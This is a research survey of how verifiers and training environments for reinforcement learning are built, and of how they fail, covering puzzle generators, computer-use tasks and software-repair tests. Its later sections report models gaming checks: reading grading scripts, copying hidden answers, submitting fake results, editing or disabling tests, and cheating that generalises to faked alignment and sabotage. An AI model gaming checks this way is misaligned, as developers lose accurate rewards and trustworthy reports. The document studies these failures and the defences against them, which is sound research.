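The verifier checks that the expression contains only numbers, brackets and the four basic operations, uses 3, 7 and 25 once each, and equals 68. These checks don't use the planted expression, so the generator can discard it, and a policy that writes 3 × 25 − 7 also earns the reward. Other tasks have solutions that differ more, such as 1 + 2 + 3 and 1 × 2 × 3 when the numbers are 1, 2 and 3 and the target is 6. The documentation of Reasoning Gym, a library of generators, gives Countdown and Rubik's Cube as tasks with many correct solutions, which is why the library can check an answer by procedure instead of comparing it with a stored one.

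If the programmer forgot to check which numbers the expression uses, the answer "68" would earn full reward, because 68 is an expression whose value is 68. The policy could exploit this false positive on every Countdown task by answering with the target number. False negatives can come from the code that finds the expression. A Countdown verifier in the training library Oumi, adapted from the earlier project TinyZero, keeps only the last line of the response and takes the last marked answer in it. If the policy marks a correct expression and then adds a remark on a new line, the verifier finds no answer.

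Solving these puzzles is much harder than checking them. Three numbers allow 6 orders, 16 pairs of operations and 2 ways to place brackets, or 192 expressions. Six numbers allow about 31 million expressions, many of them equivalent, but checking one takes only five arithmetic operations.

Some generators compute the solution instead of planting it. A program can draw a random maze and find the shortest path with a standard algorithm. For Sudoku, planting is easier. The program fills in a valid grid and removes some of the numbers. If it removes too many, the puzzle has several solutions, and a verifier that compares answers with the original grid will reject solutions that a check of the rows, columns and boxes would accept.

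### Reasoning Gym's hundred generators

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presented more than 100 task generators with verifiers. The tasks include prime factorization, logic puzzles, mazes, Sudoku and reading words drawn in large letters made of symbols. Programmers can adjust a task's difficulty, structure and wording separately.

Generated tasks can still be faulty. The paper's example maze question includes an instruction to output a sequence of directions, but ends with a request for "the length of the shortest path". The stored answer is "up right right", although 3 would correctly answer the final request. Every maze question made from that template has the same ambiguity.

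Generated tasks can also repeat, depending on the settings, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that no two are identical. The default range for prime factorization is 2 to 1,000, which allows only 999 different questions, so a training set of 20,000 would repeat each about 20 times. Some answers are also easy to guess, although the tasks are meant to have large solution spaces. A puzzle about which of two people is lying has only four possible answers, so random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

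A generator's main advantage over a fixed collection is control over difficulty. Once the policy solves a problem every time, the generator can replace it with a harder one. Stojanovski and colleagues tested this on spelling words backwards. One run began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever accuracy exceeded 70% over 20 training steps, while the other drew words of all lengths throughout. The run with increasing difficulty learned faster and ended with better results, even on the longest words. The task is very simple, however, and word length is an unusually good guide to its difficulty.

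Other difficulty settings are less reliable. In four-by-four Sudoku, the "easy" version removes 8 to 12 of the 16 numbers, while the "hard" version removes only 6 to 10.

To test whether practice on one category of tasks improves performance on others, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy on algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and on geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. The geometry questions require a particular format, with decimals rounded to three places, so the starting score of 0.8% may partly reflect badly formatted answers. Training on algebra or games slightly lowered the score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles.

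The researchers also trained two models on generated mathematics tasks and tested them on GSM8K and MATH:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1 → 77.6 | 45.1 → 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2 → 76.7 | 48.5 → 58.2 |

The gains on GSM8K are smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 points, and Llama's gain on MATH could also be due to chance. Qwen's remaining gain of 9.7 points on MATH is weak evidence that training on the puzzles improved its mathematics, because Shao and colleagues found a similar difference between Qwen and Llama models when they used random rewards.

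Since the tasks come with exact answers, researchers also use the library's arithmetic generators to study what faulty verifiers do to training.

### ReSyn: a model writes the generators

People wrote Reasoning Gym's generators by hand. *RLVE* (2025) extended this approach to 400 hand-built environments, each a generator together with its verifier. The paper points out that nobody needs a language model to sort a list, since a sorting program is faster and more reliable. Such a task is valuable because the model practises reasoning when it sorts without the program.

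In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the environments instead. Their pipeline, ReSyn, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 at every stage. It started from about 100 topic keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling". For each keyword, the model wrote eight Python environments, each with three functions to sample a problem, word the question and check the answer.

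In one of these environments, the task is to find the path with the smallest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down from the top left corner to the bottom right. The example grid has the rows 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2, and 20 possible paths. The verifier finds the smallest sum by going cell by cell and adding each number to the smaller of the totals above it and to its left. The total in the last cell is 24, the sum along the path straight down the left side and then along the bottom. The difficulty setting controls the size of the grid, and the largest, seven by seven, has 924 paths.

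Because the model can write bad verifiers, the pipeline filters the environments. The same model checks that the questions are clear and free of loopholes, and that each verifier either checks answers without a stored reference or relies on computation that would be hard to do by hand. Environments that fail get one round of feedback and revision. Finally, the model attempts the problems at five levels of difficulty, and the pipeline keeps an environment only if the solve rate falls significantly as the level rises. This test would catch mislabelled settings like those for the small Sudoku. About half of the environments, 418, passed every filter and supplied 16,000 training problems.

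Training on these problems improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all four tests. Its score rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 kinds of reasoning task, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K. On the 2024 AIME competition it rose from 9.8% to 14.0%.

The gain on BBH needs qualification because the researchers drew some of their keywords from BBH's own tasks. These keywords are too short to leak questions, but they direct training toward the test's topics. The gain also shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8 when the prompt included three worked examples. On BBEH, a harder version of the test, the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving the most common answer to each kind of task would score 13.1%.

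ReSyn also compares its model with one trained on SynLogic, a set of 35 hand-written tasks. The SynLogic model scored 66.5% on BBH and 8.0% on BBEH, according to SynLogic's developers. ReSyn found that the developers' method of extracting answers understated the starting model's BBH score, so part of the ReSyn model's lead may come from the scoring.

The comparisons within ReSyn are better evidence, because the scoring was the same throughout. The researchers trained on three kinds of reward:

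| What set the reward | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier written by the model | 75.2 | 14.6 |
| A reference answer computed by the model's code | 74.9 | 14.2 |
| A reference answer that the model reasoned out in words | 68.8 | 14.3 |

The paper argues that a model can specify how to check a problem it couldn't solve. The BBH scores support a slightly different conclusion, because using code instead of the model's own reasoning made a large difference, but it hardly mattered whether the code checked the answer directly or produced a reference answer. On BBEH, all three methods did about equally well.

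Another experiment kept the number of problems at about 16,000 and varied the number of environments. The BBH score was 75.2% with 400 environments, 69.9% with 100, and 71.2% with 25. Since 25 environments scored higher than 100, the result probably depended on which environments were sampled as well as how many.

### Absolute Zero: a model sets its own tasks

In ReSyn, a stronger model prepares the tasks before training begins. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the policy invent its own tasks during training, with a Python interpreter as the verifier. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The policy writes the program and the input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice.

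Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number and the input is 482, so the output is 14. Hiding one part at a time gives three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the policy sees the program and 482 and has to predict 14.
- In abduction, it sees the program and 14 and has to find an input that gives 14. The verifier runs the program on the answer, so 59 and 77 are as good as 482.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The verifier also tests the program on pairs that the policy hasn't seen, so a program that merely lists the visible pairs fails.

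To discourage the policy from setting itself trivial tasks, the system also rewards it for proposing tasks of suitable difficulty. The policy attempts each proposed task several times. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the proposal earns nothing. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the solve rate. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. The formula therefore gives the largest reward for tasks that the policy can barely solve, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty.

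After this training, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6, but it started from the general Qwen2.5-7B model instead of the coding version. When Zhao and colleagues used that general model, their reported gains imply an average of about 46.8. So from the same starting model, self-made tasks did slightly worse than human-selected ones. The same was true with Llama-3.1-8B (19.2 against 20.5).

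"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The starting models had already learned from large amounts of human code and mathematics. The labels come from running programs in an interpreter, so they are rarely wrong, but running a program can't show whether the task was worth practising.

### Computer tasks checked by the state they leave

Many useful tasks have no answer to write down. If someone asks an agent to export a spreadsheet or change a setting, it can get there through many different sequences of clicks. The verifier therefore inspects what the agent leaves behind, such as files, application settings or entries in a database. (Tests play a similar role for changes to code repositories.)

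Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026), in *UI-Mate*, automated the construction of these tasks for an agent that works from screenshots. One AI system, the generator, prepares the files and applications, together with a reference state in which the task is complete. A separate system writes the verifier from the task's specification, without seeing how the generator reached the reference state. Every task must then meet two conditions:

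R(starting state) = 0 and R(reference end state) = 1

R is the verifier's reward. The first condition excludes tasks that are already complete and verifiers that accept everything. The second excludes verifiers that reject everything, including the generator's own solution.

A poor verifier can meet both conditions. Suppose the task is to export the March sheet of a budget as "March.pdf", and the verifier checks only that a file with that name exists. The file is missing at the start and present at the end, so the verifier returns 0 and then 1, as required. But an agent could earn the reward by saving an empty file under that name. A verifier that required an exact copy of the reference file would also meet both conditions, but it could reject a correct export with a different creation time. The generator and the verifier may also be based on the same misinterpretation of the instruction,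 in which case their results would match but be wrong.

A refinement stage therefore tests each verifier on more end states. A hard negative is a plausible but wrong result, such as the April sheet saved as "March.pdf", which the verifier should reject. An alternative positive is a correct result that differs from the reference, such as an export made through the print menu, which the verifier should accept. The verifier must also report on each requirement separately, so that a failure shows which part needs repair.

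Real attempts by agents reveal other problems, such as an application that stores a correct result in an unexpected form. To fix a problem, the system can change the verifier, the setup, the reference state or, if the request is ambiguous, the instruction. Each revised task must pass all the tests again, and the system reverses changes that fix one problem but cause another. These tests are much stronger than the two original conditions, but they cover only the mistakes that the refinement stage constructs or agents happen to make.

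System failures need to be handled separately from bad attempts. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), about a common interface for training environments, describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. When the rendering or scoring software failed, the system returned a reward of zero, as if the painting were bad. The developer changed the system to exclude those attempts from the training group. *UI-Mate* also discards attempts spoiled by environment faults.

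A single reward at the end is also harder to use for long tasks. Failed attempts often contain more steps, so they get more weight if each step counts equally. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 10 steps and another fails after 30. Subtracting the mean reward per attempt, 0.5, gives each step +0.5 in the successful attempt and −0.5 in the failed one, for a total of −10. UI-Mate instead averages the reward over steps, which gives 10/40 = 0.25. Each step then gets +0.75 in the successful attempt and −0.25 in the failed one, for a total of zero.

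The resulting 27-billion-parameter model scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of general computer use. On the team's own test of long office tasks, it completed 41.0%, 17.7 percentage points more than the model it started from. Supervised training on recorded tasks contributed to both results, so they don't measure the benefit of better verifiers.

### Exploits in shared workspaces

Even a careful end-state check can fail if the agent can access the checking program or its data. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often 13 models take such shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Its tasks involve data files and programs in a command-line workspace rather than on-screen applications. As in many public tests, the agent can read grading scripts and other material in the workspace.

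In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 looked through the folders, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented scores, which passed.

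Thaman logged every command and counted a run as an exploit if the agent used such a shortcut, even if its final answer was correct. Each task also had a hard version with more data, tighter limits and stricter requirements, but the same opportunities to cheat. These are the rates for five of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
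| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

All 13 models exploited the hard tasks more often than the standard ones. Chance could explain the increase for the two Claude models, but not the overall pattern. The reason may be that shortcuts become more attractive as honest work gets longer. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. Developers have since released much newer models, so the individual rates are mainly of historical interest.

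DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning on checked rewards, while V3 was trained mainly on worked examples. The difference in their exploit rates suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the shortcuts, though the two training processes also differ in other ways.

Thaman secured the workspace by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code, varying intermediate results and checking each step explicitly. Averaged over all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Developers can therefore remove many opportunities to cheat without making the task harder for honest agents. But these models had finished training before they encountered the defences. A policy trained in the secured workspace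 for thousands of steps would have many more chances to find any remaining gaps.

### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Restricting access doesn't help if the answer itself can exploit the check. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains, some going east and some west, and has to find a logical rule that separates them. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

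Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the ordinary verifier applies the model's rule to the trains and checks whether every label is correct. A model can pass this check by writing only "train0 goes east". This statement gives the right label for both trains, but it isn't a rule and couldn't classify a new train. Some models made such statements look like rules, for example by writing that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars identified by name.

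The researchers' stricter check renames the trains and cars but keeps their properties. If train0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still works, but "train0 goes east" no longer refers to any train. An answer that passes the ordinary check but fails after the renaming counts as a shortcut.

On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, used shortcuts on 184 of 250 tasks and found a valid rule on only 3%. The full GPT-5 used a shortcut on only one hard task. GPT-5 Mini used more shortcuts as the researchers allowed it more reasoning, from none at the lowest setting to more than 80 across all 1,000 tasks at the highest. The models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR used no shortcuts. However, the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models trained with RLVR, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, also used none. OLMo-3.1 32B, which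 was trained with RLVR for longer, used 13.

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, changing only the verifier. In the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, rewards under the ordinary and stricter checks rose together for about 250 steps. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the copy trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is good evidence that the weak check caused the behaviour, though it comes from one model size and one kind of puzzle.

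The stricter check closes only one loophole, because renaming leaves properties such as colour unchanged. A policy could still describe each eastbound train in full and join the descriptions with "or". This answer would pass both checks as long as no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions, but it would miss the general pattern. A generator that chose the rule itself could catch this by generating new trains, labelling them with the rule and testing the policy's answer on them.

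## Software repairs checked by running tests

Software projects often include tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A good set of tests is a ready-made verifier because it can check a repair that nobody has seen before. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, holds millions of past repairs, many of them with tests. Developers now turn these into hundreds of thousands of training tasks.

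But programmers wrote those tests to check their own changes, and tests that do this well can still be poor rewards. Some wrong repairs pass and some correct ones fail. A policy that can edit files may also be able to edit the tests.

### From a repository to a training task

A repository is a project's code together with its history. A patch is a list of lines to remove and add. Users report problems in written issues, and a programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark drawn from 12 Python repositories, set the pattern that most training collections follow:

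1. Build a runnable copy. The project goes into a container, a sealed package with the right version of the language and every library it needs.
2. Find or insert a bug. The builder either goes back to the code just before a real repair or damages working code.
3. Run the tests on the broken code and on the repaired code. Tests that fail before the repair and pass after it (fail-to-pass tests) show that the bug is gone. Tests that pass both times (pass-to-pass tests) guard against new damage.
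4. Describe the problem, with the original issue or with a text that a model writes.
5. Hide the tests, let the policy edit the code, then put the tests back and run them. The reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a web shop has a function `page_count(items, per_page)` that returns how many pages a list of products needs. It divides and rounds down, so 27 products at ten per page get two pages, and the last seven disappear. The programmer's fix rounds up instead. The project has tests for 0, 20 and 27 products, and the policy submits a patch that rounds to the nearest whole number:

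| Products, ten per page | Correct page count | Before the repair | With the policy's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 27 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 23 (no test) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The test with 27 products is fail-to-pass and the other two are pass-to-pass. The policy's patch passes all three tests and earns full reward, but a shop with 23 products still loses its last three. The tests run every line of the function, so a standard coverage report would show 100%, but that figure doesn't measure how many different inputs the tests try. A patch with a hard-coded answer for 27 would pass too, like the fake Fibonacci function earlier. A fourth test with 23 products would catch both patches. No finite list of tests covers every input, which is why proving a program correct is attractive.

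### Inserted bugs and recovered ones

The slow part of this work is making old code run. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, avoided most of it by preparing one working container per repository and then inserting many bugs into it. An agent installed the project and ran its tests, and a person spent about seven minutes per repository checking the instructions. The team used five ways of making bugs, and kept a bug only if it broke at least one test that had passed before:

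| How the bug gets in | Share of bugs that broke a test | Tasks | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a mistake on request | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ |
| A program alters the code, for example by deleting a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0 |
| Several existing bugs go into one task | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ |

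The result was 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories. They cost $1,360, or under three cents each, and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. That price includes issue texts for only about 10,000 of the bugs. Texts for the rest, at 2.54 cents each, would add roughly $1,000.

The yields are low partly because test coverage is limited, and a harmful change that makes no test fail is discarded. This filter guarantees that the tests detect the inserted bug, but a bad repair could still pass them.

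Bugs that are easy to produce can be good training material. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each kind of task, using at most 507 successful attempts per kind. Undone pull requests gave the best score, 9.2%, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by engineers. Rewritten functions (8.8%) and bugs made by a program (8.6%) were within the margin of error of that score. Mistakes that a model added on request, the largest group, did clearly worse at 5.7%. To make such bugs more realistic, *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) derives them from historical fixes, 13,407 in all, across 688 repositories.

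*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) built its 8,135 tasks from commits, the individual recorded changes in a project's history. Commits far outnumber pull requests with a linked issue, but they often lack a problem description and sometimes lack tests. So a model wrote the missing tests, and wrote the issue text from the code change and the failing tests. Models trained on 400 attempts with generated issues scored 27.8% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly the same as the 28.0% scored by models trained on 400 attempts with real issues.

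Both projects got their main results by training smaller models on a Claude model's attempts, filtered by the tests, rather than through RLVR. The tests still determine what the model learns from, so their errors enter the training data either way.

### Nearly 200,000 public tasks

Later collections returned to real pull requests and automated the installation. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, report how many pull requests survived each stage:

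| Requirement, added one at a time | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| From a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
| Clear issue text, according to three models | 33,049 |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 |

About one pull request in 900 became a task. The worst losses came when the team tried to run the code, which eliminated 93% of the candidates that reached this stage. The installation agent had only one try per repository. In a separate experiment on 103 tasks with installations known to work, its best configuration succeeded 27.1% of the time with one try and 62.7% with ten, so allowing more tries would have saved many more candidates. The last stage removed flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably and would add noise to the reward.

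Badertdinov and colleagues spent only about $1,900 on model calls for installation, but also needed 26,400 hours of computing jobs to build and validate the tasks. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the costs of a real-repair collection more fully in *daVinci-Env*. They spent $891,000 on building 45,320 Python environments, about $20 each, and another $576,000 on sampling attempts and selecting tasks of suitable difficulty, which left about 9,000 environments.

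Companies build larger collections for their own models. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 environments in 12 languages and reports that better tooling raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team built 807,693 environments. The team's agent writes a checking script for each pull request, and the script must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.

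A poor verifier can meet this condition, as it could in UI-Mate. Some scripts searched the source files for the text of the known fix without running the program, so they would reject a correct repair that was written differently and accept a broken program that contained the expected text. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that met the condition for 85.0% of them, but this included 7.2 percentage points from scripts that a detector flagged as superficial. Chen and colleagues therefore run the detector while the agent is still working, so that the agent has to try again if its script is flagged.

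Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* reports about 198,000 software engineering tasks from publicly available collections as of July 2026, in more than 20 languages. The company, which sells computing for training, had gathered them behind a common interface. SWE-smith, now extended beyond Python, accounts for 83,519 of the tasks.

Not all of the published tasks are usable. Prime Intellect reran several collections in fresh containers to check that each task's tests pass with the reference fix and fail without it. R2E-Gym's curated subset lost only 56 of 4,578 tasks. Scale-SWE, another Python collection, went from 20,181 to 17,202, and Multi-SWE, which covers seven languages, went from 4,703 to 2,232. Some Multi-SWE tasks gave full reward for no edits. The filtered version of SWE-rebench V2 has 6,275 of the original 32,079 tasks, partly because Prime Intellect dropped whole languages whose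 containers had broken. A task that worked when it was published may not work a year later, because packages and network services change.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

Running the reference fix can't reveal that a test rejects other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features not mentioned in the task description.

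One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the programmer chose and that doesn't appear in the issue. Any repair without a function of that name fails before the tests start. In another task, the original pull request fixed three problems, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 found hard. It corresponds to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks that o3 solved. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead, but withdrew the recommendation after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. This time the flaws included tests that check too little, so incomplete repairs pass.

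These are benchmarks for comparing models, but builders make training tasks from pull requests in the same way and usually review them less. A task whose tests reject every correct repair gives no training signal. The effect can be worse if the policy saw the original fix during pretraining, because RLVR would then reward it for recalling that fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter name recalled from the software's release notes.

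Badertdinov and colleagues reduce the problem by listing, with each task, the names and signatures of the functions that the tests call. They also had a model label tasks with likely defects, such as unstated names. On a sample of 60 tasks, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of those labelled clean within three attempts and 6% of those labelled defective. The labels seem useful, although they could partly reflect how hard the tasks are.

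### How often wrong repairs pass

The rounding patch in the web shop is the opposite error, a false positive. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily a model can produce a false positive on purpose. The audit covered 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from two Python projects. An attacking model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.

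Passing the tests isn't enough to show that such a patch is wrong, since the attacker may have solved the problem by accident. Rajan therefore ran each passing patch and the reference fix on six to twelve further inputs and compared the results. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference on some input. The stricter count includes only inputs that the issue itself describes:

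| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Different on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the study reported 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, and other papers still quote roughly that figure. It was too high because three of the 14 tasks had passed only with essentially the reference fix. Comparing exploits with the reference fix matters even more when the attacker can't see it. In that setting, 31% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's passing "exploits" matched the real repair except for trivial differences.

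The rates depend heavily on the attacker, so there is no single proportion of hackable tasks. The third row is probably the closest to RLVR, where the policy doesn't see the reference fix, though it usually doesn't see the hidden tests either. Also, a patch that differs from the reference may be a legitimate alternative. Still, some exploits were blatant, such as one that made the repair take effect only for the exact file names in the tests.

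The rate of wrong repairs when nobody asks for them is a better guide to training. Rajan examined the successful attempts that Yang and colleagues had used to train their SWE-smith model. Of 873 whose patches differed in text from the reference, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case that the issue described. Most of those differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A reviewing model classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong repairs, and adding a second reviewer gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% for Nvidia's newer Open-SWE-Traces. No person labelled these cases, so the rates are approximate.

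The wrong repairs included a function that loaded only 400 of 589 components and a login service that had lost two of its security checks. Another patch detected the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers. A few of these repairs were cheating, but most were partial repairs that a hurried programmer might also submit.

Tests that a model writes to catch more faulty repairs need to be checked themselves. In Rajan's experiment, 65 of 105 model-written tests (61.9%) failed on the reference fix, because of faults such as a wrong import or an expectation that contradicted the function's documentation. Adding them unchecked would have replaced false positives with false negatives. A second model judged whether each new test blocked its exploit, and it was wrong in 30 of the 61 verdicts that could be settled by running the code. In one run it reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had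 been repaired, when only one had.

Running each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch avoids this. The test should pass on the fix and fail on the patch. Rajan later used this rule to produce working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in the SWE-smith data. The harness, the software that runs the tests and turns their results into a reward, also has to count the new test. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE grade only the tests on two fixed lists, so a test outside those lists doesn't affect the reward.

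### What leaky tests do to training

A leaky test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the policy writes it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this harms training, having registered the design and main analyses in advance. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise.

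Zhang trained two sets of copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 exercises. One set got its reward from the original tests and the other from the extra tests alone. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and 400 training steps. Zhang then used the extra tests to evaluate both sets on exercises that weren't used in training.

The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On the new exercises, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat anything under 1.5 points as no meaningful loss. So a developer who judged a model by its training reward would have overestimated it, but the model was hardly worse than one trained with the stricter tests.

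The likely reason is that the policy never learned to seek out the leaks. False positives made up about the same share of its answers at the start and end of training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. These looked like genuine attempts with a bug. When Zhang checked the rewarded false positives under rules that people had settled, only about 48% were verifiably wrong. Flaws in the extra tests account for some of the others, so the "strict" reward was also flawed.

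Sampling 16 answers per exercise before training predicted fairly well which exercises would leak (rank correlation 0.80). This check takes little compute, and any developer could run it.

The results held in two other model families of similar size. But the experiments used small models, short exercises and brief training runs, and a model repairing a real repository has many more ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. *Arctic-SWE* compared original and strengthened tests on 4,889 repository tasks and, according to Rajan, found gains from the strengthened ones. Each finding may hold for its own kind of task.

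### When the policy can change the check

A policy that repairs software needs permission to edit files and run commands. If the harness runs in the same container, the policy may be able to change a test or the recorded outcome, or read the answers, as agents did in the shared workspaces described earlier. Prime Intellect has seen this happen in its own training runs. The policy could read the grading tests in R2E-Gym's original containers and the grading scripts in Multi-SWE's, so the company now keeps this material out of the container until scoring begins. It calls this a mitigation because grading still takes place in the container where the policy worked. A separate grading container would be safer, and the company plans to build one.

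To study tampering, researchers need to know the true reward, which is hard to establish in a large repository. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) solves this by putting the Countdown puzzle into two small files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test. The policy may rewrite both. Its reward depends on whether the test passes, while the researchers separately check the expression against the original puzzle. A passing test with a wrong expression counts as reward hacking.

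They first trained eight ordinary models with RLVR. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle even though the loophole was available throughout.

The results changed when the six honest models first imitated solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions and followed common practice by keeping only those that passed the test, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these had passed because o4-mini tampered with the files when it couldn't find an answer. The models almost never cheated after the imitation stage, but during RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within about 100 steps and came to do so in 80% to 90% of attempts. Their true success rate fell while the reward rose.

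Fewer than 200 bad examples were therefore enough to prepare some models for cheating, and the filter let them through because it relied on the same faulty check. But cheating stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% in two smaller models. In another experiment, the team kept the total at 2,000 examples and raised the share of bad ones from 5% to 10% and 20%. Cheating began earlier at the higher shares.

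The bad examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from RLVR alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. Some of the trained models later cheated in ordinary programming exercises as well.

Even imperfect human demonstrations can help reduce cheating. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a policy on Countdown-Code with a second reward for resembling a set of demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. The policy became almost as accurate as one trained on the true reward and rarely cheated. The method needs mostly honest demonstrations, so it would be harder to apply to tasks that people can't yet do well.

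### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

A policy that cheats on tests produces bad software, but a larger worry is that the cheating could spread to other behavior. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they were open to such cheating.

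The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it began to do worse on tests unrelated to earning reward on code. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

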